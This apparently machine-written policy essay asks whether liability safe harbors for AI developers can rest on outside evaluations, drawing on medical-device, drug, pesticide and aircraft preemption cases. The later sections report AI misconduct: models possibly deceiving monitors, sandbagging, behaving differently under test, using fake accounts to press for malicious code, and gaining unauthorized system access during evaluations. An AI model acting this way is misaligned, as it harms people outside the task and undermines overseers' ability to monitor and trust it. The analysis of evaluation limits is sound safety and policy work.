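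Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help its customers infringe. But she thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, and had upset the bargain Congress made in 1998. Internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability," she wrote, regardless of what they know about their users or whether they act on it. They therefore have little reason to keep meeting the safe harbor's conditions. Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under the company's preferred rule, according to Mass Law Blog.

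Thomas and Sotomayor can both be right, because he was interpreting the statute and she was predicting how companies would behave. Cotropia and Gibson reply to critics that the DMCA is not a dead letter, since Congress meant it to give services a minimum level of protection while courts worked out who was liable. Their argument is a good defense of the ruling, but it does not give Cox a reason to cut off a customer.

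The effect on hosts is less certain. Cotropia and Gibson expect sites such as YouTube to argue that they lack the necessary intent even after a copyright owner tells them about a particular video. The Court did not decide whether a service can still be liable for profiting from infringement it could have stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) reports that lawyers think copyright owners now have a harder case to make and will probably turn to Congress. A host that still fears infringement claims has a reason to keep answering notices.

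A company will meet a safe harbor's conditions only if doing so costs less than the liability it avoids. If annual verification costs an AI developer $10 million and removes $40 million a year in expected damages, the developer will sign up. If courts then narrow the underlying law so that the developer's expected damages fall to $5 million a year, it will drop out, even though the safe harbor has not changed.

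*Cox* interprets federal copyright law, so it does not settle what AI developers owe the victims of misuse. The hospitals would sue under state negligence law, which requires carelessness rather than intent. But state courts could decide for their own reasons that developers are not responsible for their users' crimes, as some have done for gun makers. Developers would then have much less reason to join Ohio's voluntary verification program. They might still seek immunity under the Illinois bill because publishing two documents takes little effort. They would still have to comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are mandatory.

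### Whether to run a test that might find something

In April, the developer in the hospital case could have repeated its evaluation for $2 million. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the update had created a serious flaw, that the test would certainly have found it, and that fixing it would have cost $30 million. If left unfixed, the flaw would have had a 5% chance of leading to an attack that cost the hospitals $1 billion.

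Testing and fixing any flaw would then cost $8 million on average ($2 million for the test plus 20% of $30 million) and prevent $10 million in expected losses (20% × 5% × $1 billion), so a careful developer would run the test. The table shows what the developer itself would expect to pay under different rules. In every row except the last, the hospitals always win unless a shield blocks their claims.

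| Rule | Skip the test | Test and fix any flaw | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $10 million | $8 million | Test |
| Shield that the developer loses only if it knows of a flaw and leaves it | $0 | $8 million | Skip |
| Shield that requires the test and any fix | $10 million | $8 million | Test |
| Shield that requires the test and any fix, but the hospitals would win only half the time without it | $5 million | $8 million | Skip |

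Testing and then leaving the flaw in place is never the cheapest choice, so a developer that finds a flaw will fix it. A shield that depends only on what the developer knows therefore works well after the test, but it gives the developer a strong reason not to test. Requiring the test solves that problem only if the hospitals would have a good chance of winning in court without the shield.

Developers have other reasons to test, including their reputations and their customers' demands. Knowledge can also increase a company's liability when it has no shield. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI rests largely on a rejected internal recommendation to alert the police, which would not exist if nobody at the company had reviewed the shooter's chats. But a developer cannot escape liability just by staying ignorant, because in negligence cases courts also consider what a reasonable company would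 have discovered.

Under the pending AI bills, a developer can benefit from not knowing about problems with its models. The Ohio bill penalizes a developer for failing to disclose "known shortcomings" in its safeguards. Under the RISE Act, the 30-day deadline for documenting a serious new failure starts when the developer discovers it. The Illinois bill withholds immunity from reckless developers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, so an alarming test result would be excellent evidence for the hospitals. If courts followed the YouTube ruling, a developer that knew only that people sometimes misuse its models would be better protected than one whose evaluator had shown exactly how to get around a safeguard.

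Congress had a better reason to excuse online services from monitoring than it would have to excuse AI developers. A record company can search a public site for its songs and have them removed before many more people copy them. The hospitals, by contrast, could not inspect the model's safeguards, and the attack might be the first sign that one had failed. Outside researchers could find and report some flaws if the law protected them from suits by developers. Without that protection, only the developer and the evaluators it hires are well placed to look for them.

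Lawmakers could remove the advantage of ignorance by treating a developer as if it knew whatever a reasonable test would have revealed. Courts would then have to decide, after an attack, which tests had been reasonable. Requiring a particular test by statute instead would give developers more certainty but little reason to run a harder one.

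## How deep must a review be before it replaces lawsuits?

Medical devices are a good test of this question because the FDA reviews some closely and others briefly, and the Supreme Court has ruled on both kinds. Injured patients can still sue the manufacturer over a bad design after the brief review, but usually not after the close one.

### Two routes to market

Until 1976, manufacturers could sell most new medical devices without the FDA's permission. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s. By mid-1975, investigators had linked it to 16 deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III.

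A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer must submit all known reports on the device's safety and effectiveness, descriptions of its components and manufacturing, and the proposed label. The FDA can demand more information and consult outside experts, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in a brief to the Supreme Court. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, weighing the likely benefits against the risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety.

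The easier route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that is exempt from premarket approval. Congress created this route because it had let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market and did not want their makers to have a monopoly while competitors waited for approval. But if the older device is dangerous, a new one can be just as dangerous and still count as equivalent.

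The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) cites figures from a 1987 congressional hearing showing that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) application. The FDA's fees give a more recent, though indirect, comparison. In fiscal year 2025, it charged $540,783 for a standard premarket approval application and $24,335 for a 510(k), a ratio of about 22 to 1.

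Most manufacturers take the easier route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

### Why clearance leaves suits open and approval bars them

The 1976 law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury that finds a design defective is in effect requiring a different design, so manufacturers argued that this clause blocked patients' suits. The clause blocks a suit only if the FDA has set specific requirements for the device.

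Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. In December 1990 it failed, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) process in 1982, less than two months after Medtronic applied.

The Court let Lohr's design claim go ahead because the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety. The agency had compared the lead with older ones and allowed Medtronic to sell it, without requiring any particular design. In its clearance letter, the FDA warned Medtronic that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device."

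*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval. It burst while a surgeon was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The surgeon had inflated the balloon to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight, and the label advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's. But the Court's decision did not depend on the surgeon's mistakes. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the individual device, so Riegel could not use state law to demand a safer one.

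Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, contrasts the two routes. The FDA grants premarket approval because it has found a device reasonably safe in its approved form, and the manufacturer must then make the device in that form with almost no deviations. Scalia also thought juries were badly placed to second-guess the FDA, because they see the patient a risky device injured but not the patients it saved.

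Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet patients had been suing drug makers for decades. She would have let manufacturers show the jury the FDA's approval as evidence of care. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote that even the most thorough regulation of a critical device "may fail to identify potential problems." Scalia answered that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices and not for drugs. That is a good reason for a court to treat the two products differently, but it doesn't explain why a patient with a faulty heart valve should have fewer rights than one who took a harmful drug.

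### Breaking the rules and deceiving the regulator

After premarket approval, a patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, which is based on a state duty that matches a federal requirement. Suppose the FDA approved a catheter with walls of a certain thickness and the factory made some with thinner walls. A patient injured by one of those could sue, because state law would require nothing more than the FDA did. In *Lohr* the Court reasoned that the threat of damages gives manufacturers another reason to obey federal rules. But a parallel claim does not help a patient injured by a device that was dangerous even when made exactly as approved.

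Patients also cannot sue a manufacturer for deceiving the FDA. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) describes how AcroMed, later helped by the consulting firm Buckman, sought clearance for bone screws. The FDA rejected the screws for use in the spine in 1984 and again in 1985. AcroMed and Buckman then split the device into screws and plates, renamed the parts, and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them in February 1986. Surgeons, who may legally use a device for purposes the FDA has not approved, put the screws in patients' spines.

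About 2,300 lawsuits followed, many of them alleging that the companies had lied about the intended use. All nine justices agreed that the fraud claims against Buckman must fail. The majority reasoned that punishing fraud against the FDA was the agency's own job, and that it could choose whether to seek fines, seize devices or ask for criminal charges. If juries in 50 states could judge the same applications, companies might send the FDA far more documents than it wanted, or avoid applying at all. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, accepted the result because the FDA had left the screws on the market despite knowing of the allegations. He objected that the majority's rule would leave victims without a remedy even if the FDA had found fraud and withdrawn the product.

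Together, *Riegel* and *Buckman* allow patients only a narrow set of claims. A patient must show that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, but the claim must rest on an ordinary state-law duty, such as the duty to make a product carefully, and not on the federal rule alone.

The SAFETY Act takes the opposite approach: a certified seller loses its defense if it deceived the Department of Homeland Security. Congress could do this without conflicting with *Buckman*, which concerns state claims that interfere with a federal agency. A state has less freedom. Michigan used to protect the makers of FDA-approved drugs from most lawsuits unless they had misled the FDA. One federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the FDA had found fraud, and another disagreed. The Supreme Court took up the dispute in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008) but split four to four,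 which left it unresolved.

In that case the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that the FDA has its own policy on false statements in drug applications and that anyone who suspects fraud can petition the agency, but neither would compensate a patient. If a state based an AI safe harbor on a federal agency's tests, a court might similarly block an exception for deceit while leaving the developer's protection in place. Ohio's bill is less exposed to this problem because its verifiers are private bodies that the state licenses.

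### Drugs

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The clinic had used a quick injection method that risked putting the drug into an artery. The FDA had approved Phenergan's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Levine could sue over the inadequate warning.

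The Court relied on an FDA rule that lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning before getting the FDA's approval. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both federal law and the Vermont jury. The Court said it might have ruled differently given clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. But the trial court had found that neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given the choice of injection method more than passing attention. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained that a drug maker has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning.

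Generic drugs are an awkward exception. Their labels must match the brand-name label, so their makers cannot strengthen a warning on their own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that this blocks suits against them over inadequate warnings. A patient injured by a generic therefore cannot bring the inadequate-warning claim that a patient injured by the brand-name drug can, even though the FDA has not reviewed the generic's warning any more closely.

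### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve a pesticide's label before the product goes on sale. The pesticide law's preemption clause is almost identical to the one for medical devices. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), farmers said that Dow's weedkiller had stunted their crops and that the company should have warned them not to use it on their type of soil. The EPA had chosen not to review whether the product worked. The Supreme Court held that farmers could sue as long as the state-law duty to warn was equivalent to the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides, meaning those whose labels are false or lack necessary warnings.

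Cancer claims over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, raised a harder question because the EPA had repeatedly studied whether its active ingredient, glyphosate, causes cancer. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the award 7–2. The decision blocked thousands of similar suits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026).

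In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated *Riegel* as decisive. The EPA had concluded since 1991 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a cancer warning. Monsanto had to use that label until the EPA approved or ordered another, so Missouri could not require a different one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that *Bates* was different because the EPA had not reviewed whether Dow's product worked, whereas it does review safety thoroughly.

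Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, answered that *Bates* had not depended on that distinction. Her best evidence that approval does not settle whether a label is adequate was a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999, which did not warn users about leaks. The agency soon decided that the product could leak onto users and penalized Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. The pesticide law also provides that registration, the approval that allows a product to be sold, is not a defense to federal charges. Kavanaugh replied that this provision applies only to federal enforcement, not to state lawsuits.

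Lawyers already disagree about how far the ruling extends. The law firm Dechert expects it to affect non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which have similar preemption clauses. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a narrower holding, limited to warnings the EPA had found unnecessary after assessing the data. Parts of the opinion support each reading. Kavanaugh stressed that Monsanto was relying on a specific decision about cancer, but he also wrote that approving any label reflects a judgment that it contains all necessary warnings. If courts adopt the broader view, a manufacturer could be safe from suits over a danger the EPA never considered.

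### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it finds that the design of an aircraft or engine meets federal safety standards. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed, and his widow blamed a faulty carburetor in an engine whose design the FAA had certified. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her design claim proceed.

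The court treated the certificate as proof that the design met a federal minimum, which state law could exceed. Aviation law has no preemption clause for product design and expressly preserves other legal remedies. Congress also passed a law in 1994 to limit suits over older small aircraft, which would have been largely pointless if type certificates already blocked those suits. In 2018 the same court rejected the engine maker's argument that it could not have used a safer design, because nothing showed the FAA would have refused to approve one.

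### Matching protection to the review

| Product | What the reviewer decided | Does this block design or warning suits? |
|---|---|---|
| Device with 510(k) clearance | It is equivalent to an older device | No, for design |
| Device with premarket approval | This design and label are reasonably safe and effective | Yes, except for parallel claims |
| Brand-name drug | The drug is safe and effective as labeled | Not for warnings, unless the FDA rejected the warning |
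| Generic drug | It matches the brand-name drug and label | Yes |
| Pesticide, crop damage (*Bates*) | Nothing, because the EPA skipped the question | Not if the state duty matches the federal one |
| Pesticide, cancer (*Durnell*) | The label needs no cancer warning | Yes, for warnings |
| Certified aircraft engine | The design meets minimum standards | No |

Most of these results fit the principle that protection covers only what the reviewer examined and decided. No court has adopted this as a general rule, the justices argued mainly about the wording of each statute, and generic drugs are a clear exception. But the principle explains why years of cancer studies protected Monsanto, while 20 hours spent comparing a pacemaker lead with older ones did not protect Medtronic.

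Depth alone is not enough, however. The FDA reviews drugs as rigorously as it reviews Class III devices, but Wyeth still lost because it could have improved its warning without waiting for permission. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the manufacturer had to sell the product in the form the regulator had approved. Protecting a company from blame is easier to justify when the government made the choice than when the company could have changed it by itself.

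If lawmakers applied the principle to the hospital case, the March review would protect the developer only for the model the evaluator tested and, as under Ohio's bill, only against claims about the risks the evaluator examined. The April update would not be protected, since the developer chose to release it without anyone's approval. Ohio's bill does not set a minimum depth for the verifier's check.

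That omission matters because a company whose protection depends on which risks are examined has a reason to ask for a light review of many risks.

### Can any review be good enough?

A regulator can examine a product closely and still miss a danger, because most of its evidence comes from the company that wants approval. Pesticide makers submit data on their products' harmful effects, and device makers submit reports on theirs. If a company has not run the study that would reveal a problem, a reviewer may not know to ask for it. Lawsuits can uncover what a review missed, because patients' lawyers can demand internal documents and hire their own experts. Jackson argued in *Durnell* that suits also push manufacturers to keep up with new evidence of harm. A law review note, *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, objects that *Riegel* makes patients bear the losses when the FDA approves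 a device by mistake.

Kavanaugh answered that the EPA has other sources. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face penalties, the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to act and go to court if it refuses. After an international cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, the EPA commissioned several reports. These checks did not guarantee a sound decision. In 2022, a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the Supreme Court still protected Monsanto based on the agency's long-standing position.

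Deep reviews can also shut out smaller companies. Thomas, who joined the majority in *Durnell*, complained in a separate opinion that pesticide registration is a "formidable barrier to entry" for any firm that cannot pay for scientific studies. AI start-ups could face the same barrier if protection depended on an expensive review.

Hours are a poor measure of depth. When the Supreme Court decided *Riegel* in 2008, it wrote that the FDA "spends" 1,200 hours on each application, citing *Lohr*, which had taken the number from the 1987 hearing. The figure was 21 years old, and because it was an average, it doesn't show how long the FDA spent on Riegel's catheter or whether the agency asked the right questions. A reviewer could spend 1,200 hours on an application that lacked a crucial trial, and a well-chosen test might expose a fatal flaw in an afternoon. Reviewers could also meet a statutory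 minimum number of hours by working slowly.

The legal difference between *Lohr* and *Riegel* was what the FDA had to decide before the manufacturer could sell the device, not how many hours the agency spent on review. A legislature designing a safe harbor could use the same test by requiring the reviewer to state in writing which dangers it examined, what evidence it relied on, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Courts could then compare this record with the injury, and a company could not claim protection for a danger that its reviewer had not assessed.

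## Are today's frontier model evaluations deep enough to earn immunity?

Today's evaluations of frontier models produce too little evidence to justify immunity from every legal claim about a model, even though an evaluator could record its findings and reasoning in a form that courts could use. The evaluations could justify narrower protection, because outsiders can already check some facts well, such as whether a developer followed its own published testing process.

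### What an outside evaluation involves

Recent evaluations have focused on four dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Much of the published detail concerns Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

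Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR's summary appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's abilities and risks.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that SecureBio agreed with the company about Claude Opus 4.6. Both judged the risk that the model would make a catastrophe possible to be very small but not negligible for known weapons, and low but substantially uncertain for novel ones. SecureBio published its review in July, about five months after Anthropic's report.

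METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

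| Evaluation | What the evaluator saw | Time | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (METR) | The model, with its reasoning visible; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire; one interview | 10 business days with the model | Could edit it, with METR's sign-off |
| Chemical and biological risk (SecureBio) | The unredacted report, 110 more pages, and answers to over 70 questions | Two months | Could veto or redact it |
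| Speed of AI research (METR) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information |

After eleven weeks of close study, METR's main estimate still had a wide margin of error. It was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company said in August it had not reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. If immunity depended on staying below such a threshold, a court might be unable to tell whether the developer had qualified.

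Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning about the pace of research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's right to disclose that the redactions existed and mattered is useful, but a judge could not reconstruct the assessment from the public version. A safe harbor could require the evaluator to file an unredacted copy with the government, which courts could open if someone is later hurt.

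Anthropic loosened its terms on October 15, when most of that work was already done. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. 春夏冬 reports that the six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, details of its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can insist on redactions in categories agreed beforehand and has the final say on what falls into them. METR can tell the public how much access it had. No common industry standard requires any of this, so each developer negotiates its own terms with each evaluator.

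None of these evaluations would have shown whether a released model's safeguards would stop a cyberattack, which is the main question in the hospital case. Evaluators normally switch those safeguards off for cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. But the April update weakened a safeguard, so such a test would have given the same result before and after the update.

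### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, including one it had not released. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

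Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to support its case on misalignment. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behavior without the company knowing. The company also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely, such as misbehavior that occurs only in certain situations.

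Three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and described their work as "relatively lightweight." They based their review only on the internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic later gave METR's team. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the researchers did not change any conclusions at its request.

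Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that as of July 15 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended.

According to 春夏冬, the METR researchers were not confident that the report's methods would have reliably detected the risk if it had been high. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The researchers considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also fit a category of misalignment that Anthropic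 had argued was unlikely, which weakened its reasons for expecting few others.

The public version of the report left out examples of worrying behavior by Anthropic's models and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and the models were more likely to sabotage safety research. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. They also recommended that it have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps, and consider how an AI model might distort the company's safety decisions.

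METR had also accepted an earlier conclusion of Anthropic's but not the company's evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and its wording. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no." METR said it would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

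A certificate stating only that the risk was low would have left out all of these reservations. It would also have been little help in judging the next model, because METR's main reason for confidence was that the current models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. By contrast, the FDA approves a heart valve because it is well designed, and that reason still holds for every valve made to the same design.

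### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

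In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

The Mythos 5.1 evaluation fits AAL-1, since most of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR's new access looks more like AAL-2, because its team can see how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work, without relying on a summary. But the access covers six people at one company and was less than two months old in early December.

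Demanding AAL-4 before offering any protection would be unreasonable, since even the FDA cannot rule out deception, as the bone screw case showed. The stronger objection to immunity based on AAL-1 is that auditors at that level examine a particular system, while much of the danger depends on how the company monitors, updates and protects it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Ball is one of the paper's many authors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. His own plan would grant a safe harbor based on a yearly audit, so a developer could stay protected for months after the audit's findings had become misleading.

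### Why a pass proves less for a model than for a device

The FDA approves a device for particular uses. The label on Charles Riegel's catheter gave a maximum pressure, and engineers could inflate samples to see whether they burst. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses, so an evaluator can test only some of what people might ask it to do.

A test that finds no failures can still miss a failure rate that matters at scale. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, since a safeguard that fails 1% of the time would survive 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time. If users then made a million similar attempts, as many as 10,000 could succeed. That calculation also assumes that the evaluator's attempts resemble those of real attackers. In practice, attackers look for weak spots and share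 the ones they find, unlike surgeons, who are not trying to make a catheter burst.

Tests of a model's abilities are similarly lopsided. An evaluator can prove that a model is able to carry out a complex attack by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that those instructions, tools and hours were not enough. Criminals may have months with a released model, and someone may later build software that makes it far more effective. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluations therefore provide stronger grounds for refusing to certify a model than for certifying it.

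A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, but a model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

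A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily act differently because of it, and the 2026 evidence on whether models do is disputed. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. The better behavior should continue after release if training caused it, but may stop when the test ends if awareness did. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

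Methods for testing models safely are immature too. On four occasions, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by one of Anthropic's partners. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them a real connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after noticing, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. Outside scrutiny therefore helped even before METR had read anything, but a developer that can overlook an intrusion by its own model is not yet a reliable source of evidence for immunity.

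### What evaluators can verify now

These problems matter much less when the claim is narrow, such as that a developer followed its published testing process. An auditor can check this by comparing the published process with test records and release dates, and by interviewing the staff who did the testing. The auditor does not need to predict how the model will behave, and whether the model can detect a test does not matter.

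Outsiders can also examine a single safeguard closely. In three weeks, Rein and Kaufman found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Because an evaluation like this can find faults, a favorable result is some evidence that the safeguard works.

Legal protection should cover only what an evaluation established, though. A developer could publish an undemanding process and follow it perfectly, so proof of compliance should not block a claim that the process itself was careless. A strong result for one safeguard should not protect the developer from claims about another.

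An evaluation can be useful evidence in a trial without being good enough to replace the trial. Ball might answer that an imperfect evaluation is still better than a trial because juries know even less than evaluators about AI safety, but a court has an easier question to answer. It looks back at one attack, with access to logs and internal messages, while an evaluator has to anticipate every attack.

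| Claim | Could it support a certificate today? |
|---|---|
| The developer followed its published testing process | Yes, from records and interviews |
| The released model and safeguards are the ones the evaluator tested | Yes, by comparing the files and settings |
| The developer monitors a stated share of its model's use | Yes, with access to internal systems |
| A safeguard blocked a stated share of a fixed set of attacks | Yes, for those attacks on that date |
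| Evaluators with stated tools and time could not get the model to carry out an attack | Yes, as a record of what they tried |
| The model is incapable of helping with a serious cyberattack | No, because a failed attempt does not prove inability |
| The model is not misaligned | No, because it may behave differently outside tests |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | No, because this is still a judgment on incomplete evidence |
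| The model is reasonably safe for every use | No, because nobody can list the uses |

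## What happens when a defect appears after approval?

An approval is a judgment about one product on one date, and a danger can come to light later. The reviewer may have missed a flaw that was there from the start, such as a blind spot in a bomb detector. The maker may change the product, for example by switching to a cheaper sensor that makes the detector less sensitive. Or the product may stay the same while the world changes, as when bombers find a new explosive that the detector can't detect.

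The difference matters because different people could have prevented each failure. A better review might have caught the blind spot, and the maker could have tested the cheaper sensor before using it. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the new explosive, but somebody still has to tell the airport about it.

### The SAFETY Act dispute over modified products

At first, a product automatically lost its DHS designation, and the protection that came with it, if it changed significantly. The interim rule that DHS published in the Federal Register in October 2003 defined a significant change as one that "could significantly reduce the safety or effectiveness" of the technology. Such a change might involve a new material, energy source or manufacturing process. A seller could keep the designation by having DHS approve the change in advance. DHS expected about 250 such requests a year, each taking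 10 to 20 hours to prepare.

Sellers were alarmed because a court might not decide which changes had been significant until after an attack. Suppose the maker of a bomb detector switched to a new supplier of cooling fans in 2004, and a bomb got through in 2007. The victims could argue that the new fans had let the sensor overheat. If the court agreed, the damages cap would have ended in 2004, and the maker would have sold detectors for three years without the protection it thought it had.

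DHS described the objections when it issued its final rule in 2006. The American Bar Association's public contract law section wanted a guarantee that protection could not be "stripped away after the fact by a claimant alleging a significant change." It pointed out that buyers and suppliers also relied on a designation. Another commenter feared that a seller might lose its protection because a customer altered the product without the seller's knowledge. Technical services seemed especially at risk because the work differs a little at every site.

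Some commenters and members of Congress also argued that DHS could not legally add a second way for a certified seller to lose its presumption, because the statute lets victims overcome it only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the application. This argument is less convincing than the complaint about hindsight. The statute's exception concerns the seller's conduct during DHS's review, and a product that has changed enough is no longer the one DHS reviewed.

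DHS rewrote the provision. Under the 2006 rule, a seller must promptly notify the department of any change that takes the product outside the description in its designation. DHS then has 60 days to accept the change, amend the designation, ask for more information or tell the seller to make the product fit the description again. If DHS does nothing in that time, the designation conclusively covers the changed product. The original designation stays in force during the review, and a modification can never end it automatically or retroactively. Sellers do not have to report changes that buyers make after the sale unless the sellers expressly consented to them.

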